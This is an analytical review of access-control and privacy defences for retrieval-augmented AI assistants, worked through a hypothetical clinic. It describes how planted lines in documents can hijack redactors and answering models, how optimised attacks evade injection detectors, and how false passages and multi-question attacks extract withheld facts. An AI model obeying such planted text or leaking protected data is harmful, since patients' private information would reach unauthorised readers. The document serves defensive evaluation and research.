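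Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that the components are old. Companies have used roles for decades, and other RAG pipelines already filter by role. They say the new element is the strict separation between the model's reasoning and the decision about who should receive a document.

The test of the gate used 105 documents and 24 requesters created for an imaginary clinic. The requesters included patients, doctors, nurses, billing specialists, HR managers and IT contractors. Pairing every requester with every document gives 24 × 105 = 2,520 cases, called flows. The written policy permitted 259 of them and denied 2,261, and the gate matched the policy on all 2,520.

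This shows that the program has no bugs in the cases tested, but little else, because the correct answer for each flow came from the same labels that the gate reads. The test also presented the pairs directly, without a live search, and assumed good faith from everyone. A gate that does not read questions should be hard to manipulate through them, but Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested it against adversaries.

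### When a model writes the labels

Labelling an archive by hand is tedious, so an organisation might have a language model label it once and use the gate to enforce those labels. Thornton and colleagues tried this with six models, one of them in two configurations. Each model received a document with its title and type, the list of tiers and roles, and guidance such as sending financial records to billing staff and granting as few roles as necessary. The model then wrote a label, and the gate used the new labels to decide the same 2,520 flows again.

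In the table, the first two columns of figures give the share of documents for which the model chose exactly the tier and the access-control list in the written policy. The next two give the number of flows that the gate wrongly released or refused as a result. For the last column, Thornton and colleagues had each model label every document five times from identical input and counted the decisions that changed.

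| Model | Correct tier | Correct access-control list | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
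| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

Nine in ten of the 2,520 flows were supposed to end in refusal, so measuring these errors as a share of all flows makes wrong refusals look rare. Wrong releases were 0.4% to 2.8% of the forbidden flows, while wrong refusals were 10% to 39% of the permitted ones. A clinic using GPT-5.4's labels would have turned down more than a third of legitimate requests.

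The models were much better at choosing tiers than at listing roles. Thornton and colleagues restored one field at a time to its original value and found that errors in the access-control list caused every wrong release. Many errors in the list did no harm, because a wrongly added role matters only if someone with that role is also assigned to the patient. Without the assignment check, the models' labels would presumably have led to more wrong releases.

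Bigger models did not do better. GPT-5.4 chose the most tiers correctly but the fewest access-control lists, on which it fell well behind its two smaller versions. A majority vote over five labellings didn't help much either. With it, Opus 4.8 still caused 33 wrong releases, one fewer than in its best single attempt, and Sonnet 5 caused 66, more than in any of its five single attempts.

Thornton and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information rather than ability, because a document doesn't reveal who is entitled to read it. The evidence is good, but one person's labels defined the correct answers, so a model that reasonably let nurses see a document the annotator reserved for doctors would be marked wrong. The changes in the models' answers to identical requests don't depend on the annotator, but nobody measured how much a human labeller's answers would change on a second attempt.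 Differences between companies are also hard to interpret, because the study reduced randomness where possible for the OpenAI models but not for the Anthropic models.

If missing policy is the cause, giving a model the clinic's detailed written rules might solve much of the problem. Thornton and colleagues gave the model only broad guidance. They recommend that models draft the descriptive fields and an accountable person approve the access-control list, but they have not tested that arrangement.

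They also checked the models against decisions made by other people. They took 214 disclosures of health information from a public collection of court cases and asked each model whether HIPAA permitted them. GPT-5.4-mini did best, agreeing with the court-based answer 87.8% of the time. But HIPAA prohibited only 20 of the disclosures, and the model approved 11 of those.

### Missing labels and ignored labels

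Human labellers also leave some documents unlabelled, so a gate needs a rule for them. Liu and colleagues tested this with four small models and a policy filter. When the labels were complete, the filter blocked every forbidden document. They then removed the labels from 12.5% of the forbidden documents and set the filter to "fail open", permitting anything without a label. All of the unlabelled documents got through, and the models copied passages of at least 20 tokens from most or all of them. When the filter refused unlabelled documents instead, no forbidden documents got through, and the quality of answers to ordinary questions fell only slightly.

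Privacy Conductor refuses by default, which handles missing labels but not wrong ones. In the same experiment, replacing labels with incorrect ones let through as many forbidden documents as failing open did, and the filter could not detect the error.

A correct label also doesn't keep a document's text from the model if the software that fetches the document doesn't enforce the label. In early 2026, there were reports that Microsoft's Copilot had summarised emails labelled confidential. An organisation can test for this by planting a labelled document that contains a distinctive phrase, then asking the assistant about that phrase from an account that shouldn't have access to the document.

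### A model as the filter

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed labels take a lot of work to update and are imperfect anyway. Its system describes each role in a paragraph of plain language, so an administrator can change what the role may see by rewriting the paragraph. A language model first compares the user's question with the role. The system then adds the role to the question to steer the search, generates an answer, checks the answer against the retrieved text, and has the language model compare the answer with the role too.

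Lorenzo and colleagues compared ARBITER with a static filter that matched the user's role exactly against each document's tags. The test used 603 spell descriptions from *Dungeons & Dragons*, each open to certain character classes. For example, a wizard may ask about Fireball but not Cure Wounds. Of the 389 questions, a system should block 261 and allow 128. F1 again combines the precision and recall of refusals.

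| Model | ARBITER accuracy | ARBITER F1 | Static filter accuracy | Static filter F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Phi4-14B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Lorenzo and colleagues consider the gap small enough to be promising. The precision and recall they report for Qwen2.5 imply that both systems wrongly refused about a quarter of the permitted questions, but that ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions and the static filter about 5. For a clinic worried about disclosure, that is a much bigger difference than the scores of 0.89 and 0.93 suggest.

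The comparison also makes the static filter look worse than it is. Some of its errors occurred because the retriever missed a relevant document, and others because the answering model already knew the game's rules and answered from memory. The model would not know Anna Reyes's dose unless a developer had trained it on her notes.

ARBITER's models are small and mostly date from 2024, so newer ones would probably narrow the gap. They would not remove the structural difference, which is that ARBITER's filter has to read the user's question to judge it. A clerk might word a question so that the model wrongly judges it to be about billing. Wording affects other learned filters too. Liu and colleagues cite a confidentiality filter for company documents whose recall dropped to 74% when users did not mention a project by name.

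### Pages that mix safe and sensitive facts

A strong argument for redaction is that fixed rules work on whole documents, and people do not write documents to suit the rules. Suppose the clinic recorded each visit on a single page: "Anna Reyes, 4 March. Methotrexate, 15 mg once a week. £140, unpaid." If a gate refuses the page, the clerk cannot send the bill, but if it releases the page, the clerk learns the dose. SD-RAG could mask the dose and pass on the £140.

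Privacy Conductor has this limitation, as Thornton and colleagues acknowledge. A record that contains both a diagnosis and a billing code gets one label and one decision. Their results suggest that such records are common enough to matter, since the models' remaining mistakes with tiers were concentrated in records that combined clinical and financial material, where choosing a single tier is partly arbitrary. The perfect score on 2,520 flows could not measure this kind of over-blocking, because refusing a mixed record to billing staff counted as correct if the policy denied them access, even when a clerk needed the amount.

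Mu and colleagues argue that RAG systems should control access more finely than by whole document, and at every stage from the question to the reply. The obvious way to get finer control without a model is to label smaller pieces. Lorenzo and colleagues note that Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, can already set permissions on individual fields within a document. If the clinic used a form with one box for the dose and another for the amount, a gate could release one and withhold the other.

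Rules that apply to whole chunks or fields can't separate two facts in the same sentence. For example, "Ms Reyes asked whether the £140 includes the blood test for her methotrexate" contains an amount that the clerk needs and a medicine that points to her illness. Thornton and colleagues think that labelling individual facts could make their policy more precise but would require more annotation. For an archive of letters and emails, someone would have to mark up every sentence, which a redactor does automatically but imperfectly.

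The clinic could use both. A gate would first remove every document that billing staff have no reason to see, such as psychiatric assessments, and a redactor would then mask the clinical details on the mixed pages that remained. The redactor's mistakes could expose only what was on those pages. Someone would still have to decide which pages to redact and which to withhold entirely.

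## Can instructions hidden in a document switch the control off?

A language model that redacts documents has to read them first, so anyone who can get text into the clinic's store can include instructions to try to stop it from removing anything. SD-RAG has no protection against this, because Al Masoud and colleagues assumed that nobody had planted instructions in the documents. A gate that reads only labels doesn't have this weakness, but it passes on whatever instructions a permitted document contains.

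Suppose the clerk asks whether Anna Reyes's March bill includes a blood-pressure monitor. The retriever returns the billing note, the appointment note and the supplier's leaflet. Someone at the supplier has added a line to the leaflet to the effect that nothing in the accompanying text needs to be hidden.

SD-RAG joins the three chunks before redacting them, so the redactor reads the planted line together with the dose. A masking redactor might list no phrases to mask, so the program would replace nothing and send "15 mg once a week" to the answering model. A rephrasing redactor might copy the dose into its new version. Both designs fail open, meaning that any sensitive text the redactor fails to remove reaches the answering model.

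Rephrasing gives an attacker more power than masking does, because the redactor writes everything the answering model reads. If the planted line controls the redactor, the attacker can change the bill or add further instructions. A masking redactor can only delete text, although deleting the word "unpaid" would also do harm.

The supplier can't see the clerk's screen and may gain nothing from revealing the dose there. A dishonest clerk has more reason to try to reveal it. SD-RAG doesn't pass the clerk's question to the redactor, but a clerk who can email a document into the store can put instructions to the redactor in it. Such a document is both user input and database content, which the prompt sanitization principle separates.

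The clinic could limit the damage by redacting each document separately. An instruction hidden in the leaflet could then affect only the redaction of the leaflet, which contains no secrets. However, the redactor would no longer detect facts that are sensitive only in combination with facts from other documents.

### Evidence that a redactor can be diverted

One older defence has a language model paraphrase retrieved text to try to neutralise planted instructions. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, found that the paraphrasing model carried out the planted task in 82.7% of cases. A redactor that rephrases text probably has a similar weakness, because it does a similar job. But the planted text in this test asked for a particular word, not for the release of a secret, so the figure doesn't measure how often redaction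 fails.

Models built only to detect planted instructions can fail too. Datta and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a detector built on a fine-tuned language model, and in one test it caught every ordinary attack. They then used full access to the detector to optimise a short string of text against it, and 96.5% of attacks containing the string went undetected. On a separate benchmark, between 15% and 46% of ordinary attacks succeeded despite the detector, depending on the task.

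*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and delete planted instructions. With GPT-4o in that role and Llama 3.1 8B answering questions about long research papers, attack success fell only from 92% to 74%. GPT-4o may have overlooked the instructions rather than obeyed them, but a redactor would also fail if it overlooked a dose it was meant to remove.

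A newer model would probably make a better redactor. With no defence, GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in 13% of the same cases, but those were fixed attacks that nobody had adapted to GPT-5.

### What a gate lets through

Privacy Conductor would deny the clerk the appointment note whatever the leaflet said, so the planted line could not release the dose.

The gate would also permit the leaflet, because it is labelled "public". The planted line would then reach the answering model along with the billing note, and could make the model recommend the monitor or say that Anna Reyes owes £40. If the assistant can send messages, the line could also make it send her bill to the supplier. When a doctor asks the question, the gate permits the appointment note as well, so Reyes's dose could be sent to the supplier in the same way.

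| Design | What the planted line can do to the control | What the clerk may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the answering model's prompt | Stop the model from following the rule | The dose |
| Masking redactor | Make the redactor list nothing | The dose |
| Rephrasing redactor | Make the redactor keep the dose or add text | The dose and false statements |
| Gate | Nothing | Permitted facts and false statements |

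A program could make masking safer by blocking any clinical note for which the redactor lists no phrases. An attacker who knew about this check could try to make the redactor list only harmless phrases.

A document can influence a gate indirectly if a language model writes the labels. Thornton and colleagues gave their models one document at a time, so planted text could have changed only its own document's label. Changing that label might help an attacker reach more readers, but it would not release Anna Reyes's note. A clinic would lose this protection if it had a model label documents in batches.

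### Removing the text that a model obeys

A sanitiser could delete the planted line before any other model reads it. But the sanitiser must read the leaflet too, so its design has to prevent planted text from taking control of it.

PISanitizer uses a language model and ignores what it writes. Geng and colleagues prompt a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to follow any instructions it finds in the retrieved text. The model generates a single token, and a program measures how much attention the model paid to each part of the text in doing so. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. If a(l,h,k) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to token k, and each layer has H heads, the token's score is:

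s(k) = max over l of (1/H) Σₕ a(l,h,k)

The formula averages the weights within each layer and takes the highest average, because only some layers respond strongly to instructions. The program then takes four steps:

1. It smooths the scores along the text, since an instruction is usually a run of neighbouring tokens.
2. It finds the peaks and merges those that are close together.
3. It deletes the highest-scoring group of tokens if the score exceeds a threshold.
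4. It repeats the process until it finds nothing to delete, up to a maximum of five rounds.

In the clinic, the leaflet's description of the monitor should score low and the planted line should score high. Geng and colleagues argue that attackers face a dilemma, because the more strongly a line compels a model to follow it, the more attention it attracts and the easier it is to find. An attacker also gains nothing by controlling what the sanitising model writes, because the program discards that output.

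PISanitizer deleted less than one token per document on average from clean text in six public collections of research papers, encyclopaedia articles, government reports, news and code. Task scores did not change. Clinic documents contain many more genuine instructions, such as "take once a week" or "pay within 14 days". Geng and colleagues assume that retrieved text generally contains no instructions, so their results don't show how often PISanitizer would delete these. If it removed "once a week" from a methotrexate prescription, a doctor could get a dangerous answer.

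### Comparing each sentence with the task

SONAR, which Datta and colleagues designed, uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model does not generate text and cannot carry out an instruction in a planted sentence, though it can misjudge the sentence.

SONAR compares every retrieved sentence Sᵢ with a trusted instruction I, such as the user's question. It calculates two signals:

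aᵢ = P(I implies Sᵢ) − P(I contradicts Sᵢ)

cᵢ = P(Sᵢ contradicts I)

An ordinary fact neither follows from the question nor contradicts it, so both signals should be near zero. A sentence that tries to replace the task should have a low aᵢ and a high cᵢ. SONAR converts each signal to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average for that text, and adds them:

qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ)

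SONAR flags a sentence if its qᵢ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average q. Suppose the clinic retrieves five sentences. Four have a = 0 and c = 0.02, and the planted one has a = −0.30 and c = 0.20. The planted sentence is two standard deviations from the average on each signal, so its q is 4, while the others have a q of −1. The threshold is 3, so SONAR flags the planted sentence even though its contradiction probability of 0.20 is low in absolute terms.

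This calculation works only if planted sentences are a minority. If two of the five sentences had the planted sentence's scores, each would have a q of about 2.4 and fall below the threshold. SONAR therefore also flags any sentence that the model classifies as a command. If no sentence qualifies, it flags the one with the highest q.

SONAR then also deletes nearby sentences that fit the task poorly or are close in meaning to a flagged sentence. When Datta and colleagues removed this step, attacks that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions succeeded 25% of the time instead of 1%.

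SONAR always flags something, so it deletes at least one sentence from any text with two or more sentences, even if the text is clean. Across five answering models, this lowered scores on clean tasks by about four percentage points. The loss would be worse for the clinic if the deleted sentence contained the £140. If SONAR flags every sentence, it keeps the least suspicious one, so a one-sentence text always gets through, even if an attacker planted it. Running SONAR on each short chunk separately would therefore be a mistake.

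### Keeping only what matches the question

The program in *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) keeps the passages that best match the user's question and drops the rest, without looking for instructions. This relies on the assumption that planted instructions are usually about something other than the question.

MINE divides the retrieved text into spans of at least 50 characters and converts each into a vector. It gives every span a weight, starting with equal weights that add up to 1, and adjusts them in 20 small steps to increase:

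−½ ln(1 − cos²(q, e)) − αV

Here q is the question's vector and e is the weighted average of the span vectors, scaled to length 1. The first term estimates the mutual information between the question and the selected text, and rises with their cosine similarity. V measures how widely the selected spans are scattered around e, and α controls the penalty for scatter. Phan and colleagues set α to 0.4. Finally, MINE keeps the k spans with the highest weights, where k is 5 for short texts and 40 for long ones.

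With the clinic's earlier vectors, the first term for each document on its own is 1.96 for the billing note, 1.15 for the appointment note and 0.35 for the leaflet. The scatter penalty makes it even harder for an unrelated span to stay in. On a small model, the average attack success rate was 12% without the penalty and 0.5% with it.

MINE has two obvious weaknesses. A planted line about Anna Reyes's bill could score as high as the genuine billing note. And if the retrieved text contains k or fewer spans, MINE keeps all of them, which could easily happen with the clinic's short notes.

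### How far to trust the results

The table gives attack success before and after sanitising, along with scores on clean text where the same test measured them.

| Sanitiser and task | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Clean score without it | Clean score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISanitizer, questions over several documents | 66% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PISanitizer, code completion | 73% | 0% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
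| SONAR, questions | 26.5% | 2.0% | – | – |
| SONAR, code | 83.0% | 15.0% | – | – |
| MINE, questions on short texts | 70.5% | 0.6% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| MINE, questions on long texts | 75.5% | 0.4% | – | – |

All three sanitisers remove most ordinary attacks. The tests used different models, documents and attacks, so the table can't show which one is best. SONAR does worse on code because it relies on text being made of sentences.

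Geng and colleagues used 100 examples for each task, so even a task with no successful attacks could have a true success rate of about 3%. For the tasks in the table, they counted an attack as successful only if the reply began with the text the attacker wanted. Datta and colleagues, who counted compliance anywhere in the reply, criticise this measure because a model may answer the question first and follow the planted instruction afterwards. The success rates of 1% with PISanitizer and 66% without it may therefore both be too low.

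Adaptive attackers are the more serious test. Geng and colleagues tried six attacks designed to defeat PISanitizer, including repeating the instruction, breaking it up and optimising it to attract less attention. The success rate was at most 4%. Datta and colleagues reported a maximum success rate of 2.4% against SONAR, but their optimised attack tried to reduce only the contradiction signal c. An attacker who also targeted the a signal and the check for commands might do better.

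Phan and colleagues tested MINE against an attacker who had full knowledge of it and its settings. The attacker planted two passages on the same topic as the question, at opposite ends of the text. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on short texts and 23.2% of the time on long ones, where the share of questions answered correctly also fell to 65%. The 23.2% rate is far below the 98.9% seen on long texts without a defence, but it is too high for a clinic that relies on the sanitiser to keep doses secret.

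The lower figures for PISanitizer and SONAR don't prove that these systems are more robust, because each system's designers chose the attacks used to test it. Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that had also looked nearly perfect in their designers' tests. A supplier needs only one leaflet that works, and that leaflet will keep working for every question that retrieves it until someone notices.

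### Screening the store in advance

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, look for hostile documents before anyone asks a question. They rely on the fact that attackers often plant several similar documents, so that the retriever will return more than one of them. CleanBase links each document to its nearest neighbours by vector similarity. It then keeps only the links whose similarity exceeds:

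μ + zσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of the links, and z sets how unusual a link must be. CleanBase flags any group of three or more documents that are all linked to each other. On HotpotQA, a public collection of questions, removing the flagged documents reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 97% to 6%.

Attackers can largely avoid detection by planting fewer documents or making them less alike, although Jin and colleagues found that this also made the attacks less successful. CleanBase would miss a single leaflet, because it cannot form a group of three. It might also flag the clinic's routine bills, which are similar because they share a template. Jin and colleagues say that wrongly removing documents does little harm because others contain the same knowledge. That may be true of an encyclopaedia, but a bill could be the only record of what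 a patient owes. The clinic would do better to screen only documents from outside.

A detector can also check retrieved text when a user asks a question. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a model with about half a billion parameters to read the question and the retrieved text together and classify the text as safe, suspicious or malicious. The model caught 99.4% of malicious texts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of safe ones.

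Rai also tested pairs of texts in which the same sentence was a legitimate instruction in one and an attack in the other. The detector classified both texts correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for the best public classifier tested. This is useful evidence for a clinic whose documents contain genuine instructions, but the detector still misclassified at least one text in a quarter of the pairs.

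Rai generated the training and test examples the same way and did not test adaptive attackers, so performance on real documents could be much worse. Even with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, the clinic would get about 260 false alarms for every real attack if one retrieved text in 10,000 were malicious.

### Sanitise first, then redact

A sanitiser can protect the redactor only if it runs first. If the redactor runs first, it processes the planted line and may leave the dose in the text. The sanitiser might then delete the line, but it would leave the dose, which isn't an instruction. The answering model would be safe from hijacking but could still tell the clerk how much methotrexate Anna Reyes takes.

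For the clinic, a sensible order would be the gate, the sanitiser, the redactor and then the answering model. The gate should come first because document text cannot affect it, and the later components never read the documents it denies. The sanitiser will handle unredacted notes, so the clinic must keep the sanitiser's logs away from billing staff. If the redactor rephrases text, a second sanitiser could follow it to catch any instructions that a hijacked redactor had written, but it could not hide a dose that the redactor had left in.

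SONAR and MINE aren't a perfect fit here, because both compare documents with the user's question and treat the question as trusted. In the clinic, the user may be the attacker. SONAR could instead compare the documents with the redactor's instruction, "hide doses". A line saying that nothing needs hiding should contradict that instruction more clearly than a question about a bill. Datta and colleagues did not test this. The same change would not work for MINE, which would keep passages about doses and drop the bill. PISanitizer needs no change because it doesn't use the question.

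### False statements that contain no instruction

An attacker can mislead a model without telling it to do anything. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) added one passage of at most 100 words to a document store for each question they attacked. The passage contained a false answer and a denial of the true one, but no instructions to the model. They used 100 questions from each of three public collections, choosing only ones the system had answered correctly before the attack.

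Across eight models, the false answer appeared in 31% to 94% of replies, depending on the model and the collection. The range was 86–94% for Mistral-7B, a small model, and 31–44% for GPT-5.5. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a reply that mentioned the false answer only to reject it would also count.

In the clinic, a planted letter might state that Anna Reyes owes £40 and that an earlier figure of £140 was a mistake. PISanitizer looks for text that a model obeys, but this letter contains no instructions. SONAR compares sentences with the task and does not check them against the facts. MINE would probably keep the letter because it is about her bill, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that passages of this kind are written to be on topic. One letter is also too few for CleanBase to flag. Rai's detector caught only 0.7% of 300 false passages created by PoisonedRAG, down from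 14.3% before the same model was trained on planted instructions.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five other defences, but not these sanitisers. RobustRAG, which answers from separate groups of passages and takes a vote, reduced the attack's success rate to between 3% and 42%. AstuteRAG, which has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge, reduced it to 8% with GPT-5.2 but left it at 75–86% with Mistral-7B.

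Neither defence suits the clinic. The answering model has no information about Anna Reyes beyond the documents, and the store may contain only one genuine bill, so a vote could be tied at one each. The clinic could instead label documents by source and accept amounts only from its own billing system. A fixed rule can enforce this without any check on whether a letter is true.

False statements might also disable a redactor. For example, a document that misrepresented what patients had agreed to share could lead the redactor to treat doses as permitted information. The DenialRAG experiments show that a passage can mislead a model without containing an instruction for a sanitiser to find. They measured wrong answers rather than failed redactions, so they don't show how well false statements would work against a redactor.

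### Testing a redactor through its documents

Document text cannot change a decision that a program makes from labels alone, but there is good evidence that a language model may carry out instructions in a text it was supposed to rewrite. The experiments on PISanitizer, SONAR and MINE don't show how often planted text would disable a redactor, because the protected models were doing other work, such as answering questions, summarising or writing code. A redactor may be easier to attack, since the attacker only needs it to miss something, not to produce particular words.

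A suitable test would put the secret in one document and the planted text in another, as with the appointment note and the leaflet. It would compare masking with rephrasing, and joint redaction with redacting each document separately, running each comparison with and without a sanitiser in front. Attackers should know the whole design and be able to revise their text after each attempt, and some should use only false statements. A harmless leaflet of the same length would show how much the redactor misses without an attack.

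The researchers should look for the secret in the redactor's output as well as in the final answer, because the answering model may happen to leave out a dose that the redactor missed. They should also include documents with genuine instructions, so that a sanitiser can't do well by deleting every command.

The clinic would have good reason to let its redactor read outside documents if attackers who had time to adapt could get no more doses past it than got through with the harmless leaflet. Until someone demonstrates that, it would be safer to redact a supplier's leaflet and a patient's notes in separate prompts.

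## Can withheld facts be worked out from what is released?

Suppose a police force uses SD-RAG with a rule to hide the names of people who committed minor offences. Someone asks which offence John Doe committed. The retriever finds his record, the redactor removes his name, and the assistant answers that a man did not pay for his parking spot. The redactor has applied the rule correctly, but the question supplied the name, so anyone who knows that the database contains only one John Doe can be fairly sure the answer is about him.

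Al Masoud and colleagues give this example. It works because SD-RAG searches the original text and redacts only what the search returns, so the search still finds the right record from the name in the question. If the police searched redacted copies instead, the name would match nothing, and the answer could be about any minor offender. The clinic can't redact patients' names before searching, because its clerk has to find bills by name.

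A gate that denied access to the record would also prevent the leak, but only if its refusals revealed nothing about it. If the assistant tells the clerk that it may not show Anna Reyes's psychiatric assessment, the clerk learns that she has had one. To prevent this, the assistant would have to give the same reply about a forbidden document as about one that doesn't exist.

### Outside knowledge, leftover clues and combined answers

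John Doe's case depends on outside knowledge. In the clinic, a rule that hides diagnoses but not medicines has the same weakness, because anyone who sees "methotrexate" can narrow the diagnosis to a few illnesses. SD-RAG has no safeguard against this. Al Masoud and colleagues treat constraints as independent, and the system does not check whether hiding one fact requires hiding another that implies it.

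The text around a mask can also give a fact away. Anyone who knows that this clinic's highest dose of methotrexate is 20 mg can work out the patient's dose from "Methotrexate, REDACTED, now at the highest dose we prescribe." The masks themselves carry some information, since "Diagnoses: REDACTED, REDACTED" shows that the patient has two diagnoses.

Several answers that are harmless individually can also reveal a withheld fact when combined. Suppose the clinic's eight possible doses are one to eight 2.5 mg tablets a week, and it supplies enough for four, eight or twelve weeks. A constraint hides doses, but billing staff may see what the clinic charges for. The clerk asks how many tablets were on Anna Reyes's last bill, and the assistant answers 24. The next day, the clerk asks how many weeks the supply will last, a reasonable question before preparing the next bill, and the assistant answers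 four. The clerk can now work out that her dose is six tablets, or 15 mg, a week.

| What the clerk has learned | Weekly doses that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All eight, from 2.5 mg to 20 mg |
| 24 tablets | 5 mg, 7.5 mg or 15 mg |
| A four-week supply | All eight |
| Both | 15 mg |

Twenty-four tablets over four weeks is six a week, or 15 mg a week. The length of the supply alone doesn't reveal the dose, so a redactor that checked each answer separately would have no basis for removing it. A gate would also release both the tablet count and the length of the supply, because both are on bills that the clerk may read. The information-theoretic limit on what one redacted context can reveal still applies to each answer, but the full dose can be calculated from the two contexts together.

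The clinic could add a constraint on tablet counts, but it would have to foresee every such combination. The constraint would also make it harder for the clerk to explain a bill.

Attackers can do the same on a much larger scale. *RAGFort* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that rebuild an organisation's private knowledge base from the assistant's answers. The attacker asks for finer and finer detail within a topic, then moves to related topics. Li and colleagues found that blocking only one of these paths leaves the other open, so their defence covers both. According to Liu and colleagues, the defence roughly halved the share of chunks that attackers recovered, which still leaves a lot for an attacker to find.

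### A test with three questions

Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test of how well different defences keep facts secret. They used 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half from scientific papers. People wrote three questions about facts in each document, and the attacker never saw these questions. The requester could not access some documents at all. The assistant could use others to answer questions but not quote them.

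The researchers tested four controls:

- A policy filter removes documents that the requester may not access before the answering model receives anything.
- A similarity threshold drops retrieved documents that do not match the question closely enough.
- A summary prompt tells the model to answer briefly and in its own words.
- An output guard deletes any part of the reply that matches a run of eight tokens in a protected document.

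The attacker was a program that asked up to three questions and chose each one based on what the assistant had released or refused so far. Without any control, Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, copied at least 20 consecutive tokens from the target document in 55% of cases. The output guard reduced this to 0.0%, but the attacker still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The table gives the share of facts recovered from 40 target documents with each combination of controls.

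| Controls | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 60.0% |
| Output guard | 31.7% | 48.3% |
| Summary prompt and output guard | 14.2% | 39.2% |
| Policy filter and output guard | 18.3% | 22.5% |
| Policy filter, summary prompt and output guard | 17.5% | 27.5% |

The guard did badly because it checks for copied wording, and a model can state a fact in other words. It might miss even an exact copy of a short fact, since "15 mg once a week" is only five words long. The guard acts on the model's output, so its weakness does not show that controls applied before generation fail in the same way.

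Adding the pre-generation policy filter to the guard cut recovery on Qwen3-8B by more than half, to 22.5%. The 95% intervals are wide because there were only 40 documents (37–61% for the guard alone and 13–32% with the filter), but they do not overlap. The filter blocks every forbidden document when the labels are correct, so the attacker probably recovered most of the remaining facts from documents the requester was allowed to get answers from. Some facts, especially those from Wikipedia, may also have come from the model's own knowledge.

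The clinic's mixed notes are like the documents that the assistant may use but not quote. Liu and colleagues did not test a redactor like SD-RAG's on such documents, so their results don't show how many facts an adaptive attacker would recover from redacted notes.

They tested an instruction telling the answering model not to reveal facts that it could get only from the database. When the attacker could ask seven questions, it recovered 43.8% of the facts from Qwen3-8B with the instruction and 42.5% without. A more specific rule and a newer model might do better, as in the experiment by Taraz and colleagues, but this result gives little reason to rely on a general instruction.

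With the guard on, the attacker recovered 3.3% of the facts from Qwen3-8B after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. The jump suggests that the attacker found an approach that worked, rather than slowly collecting clues. A test that stopped after two questions would have made the guard look highly effective.

The true figures may be higher, because the researchers counted a fact as recovered only if the reply contained an accepted answer. When people compared 144 replies with their sources, this automatic method had detected only 52% of the cases in which they found some recovered content. SD-RAG's keyword-based privacy score has much the same weakness.

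After the guard deleted the copied passages from Qwen3-8B's replies, a search program could still match 42.5% of the replies to the documents they came from. So removing a patient's name from one of the clinic's notes may not hide whose note it is if the visit was unusual enough.

### How often researchers test for this

Liu and colleagues also examined how the 118 papers in their survey tested their defences. In 108 papers, the researchers reported that their defence improved protection, in nine that it had mixed results, and in one that it made protection worse. But only 11 papers tested an attacker who could adapt their questions to earlier answers. The attacker got one question in 51 papers, a fixed series of questions in 31, and none in 25.

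These numbers slightly exaggerate the problem because the survey covers every kind of protection for RAG systems. 47 of the papers are about preventing manipulation or tracing sources rather than keeping secrets, and an attacker who asks follow-up questions is not always relevant to those papers.

The results on secrecy are more worrying. Only 14 of the 118 papers mainly measured whether protected wording or personal details appeared in the replies that users received. In five of those 14, an adaptive attacker recovered protected information despite the defence. This happened in only two of the other 104, but those papers mainly measured other things and so were less likely to detect leaks. Only 16 papers considered an attacker who was an authorised user, like the clinic's clerk, and the most popular test collections consist of encyclopaedia articles and web pages, which contain few secrets.

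The high success rate is therefore weak evidence that these defences would stop someone from piecing facts together. SD-RAG is among the 118, and its attacker had only one question.

### A limit that covers every route

Redaction requires someone to anticipate which facts are sensitive and what might reveal them. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting how much any single document can affect the system's output. The limit holds no matter what the attacker already knows or how they combine the answers.

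The rule has the same form as the one for *VAGUE‐Gate*, but it compares whole document stores. Let D and D′ be two stores that are identical except that one contains an extra document, such as Anna Reyes's appointment note. For every set S of possible outputs, the randomised system M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The extra document is the protected unit. The number ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely any output can become when that document is present. A small allowance, δ, covers rare failures, and in the strictest form of the guarantee δ is zero.

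Suppose the clerk thinks there is an even chance that the note is in the store. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε when δ is zero. The clerk's confidence can therefore rise to at most:

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10.

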